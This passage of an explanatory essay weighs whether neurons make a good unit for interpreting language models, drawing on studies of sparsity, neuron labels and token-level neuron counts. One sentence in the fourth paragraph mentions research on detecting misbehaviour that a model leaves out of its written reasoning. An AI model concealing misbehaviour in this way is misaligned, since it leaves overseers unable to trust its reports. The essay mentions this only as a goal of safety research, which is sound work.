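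Other work also supports describing a model in terms of its neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

These percentages depend on what counts as one job or one concept. The neuron for "John" has one job if we describe it as promoting a word, but two if we describe it as naming somebody or something. Cammarata accepts that the 90 per cent figure varies with such choices and with how weak an activation one includes. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so its label could be "Titanic" or something much broader.

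In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by asking first what a neuron does in the network's calculations and only then what the texts that activate it have in common. When they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations from the neurons they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. That is good evidence of correlation, but random text is an easy comparison. The description "ships" would probably score well for the Titanic neuron, because few random passages mention ships.

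A network can be hard to interpret even if each of its neurons is easy to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a perfect label for every neuron in the largest model, an interpreter would still have to work out how about 286,000 of them combine for one token.

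According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Anthropic's interpretability team has put less emphasis on breaking models down completely into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety soon, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning.

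The best unit may also differ between parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping patterns in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. The network's design gives some support to treating the two differently, because it applies a separate non-linear step to each neuron but not to each number in the residual stream. That step makes each neuron a unit in the network's computation, whether or not people find it a convenient unit for describing the network.

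As with the ink on the robot's tape, it matters what the rest of the system responds to. If later parts of the network respond to u and ignore a and b except as they affect u, there is a good case for calling u the symbol. If some parts respond to u and others to a alone, both may be symbols, just as English speakers use both "lightning" and "flash". But readers can't tell from the word "feature" which kind of unit a researcher has chosen. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers use it for directions in the space of activations, for entries in an autoencoder's list and for parts of a circuit. Two teams could therefore report different numbers of "lightning features" in the same model without disagreeing about what the model does.
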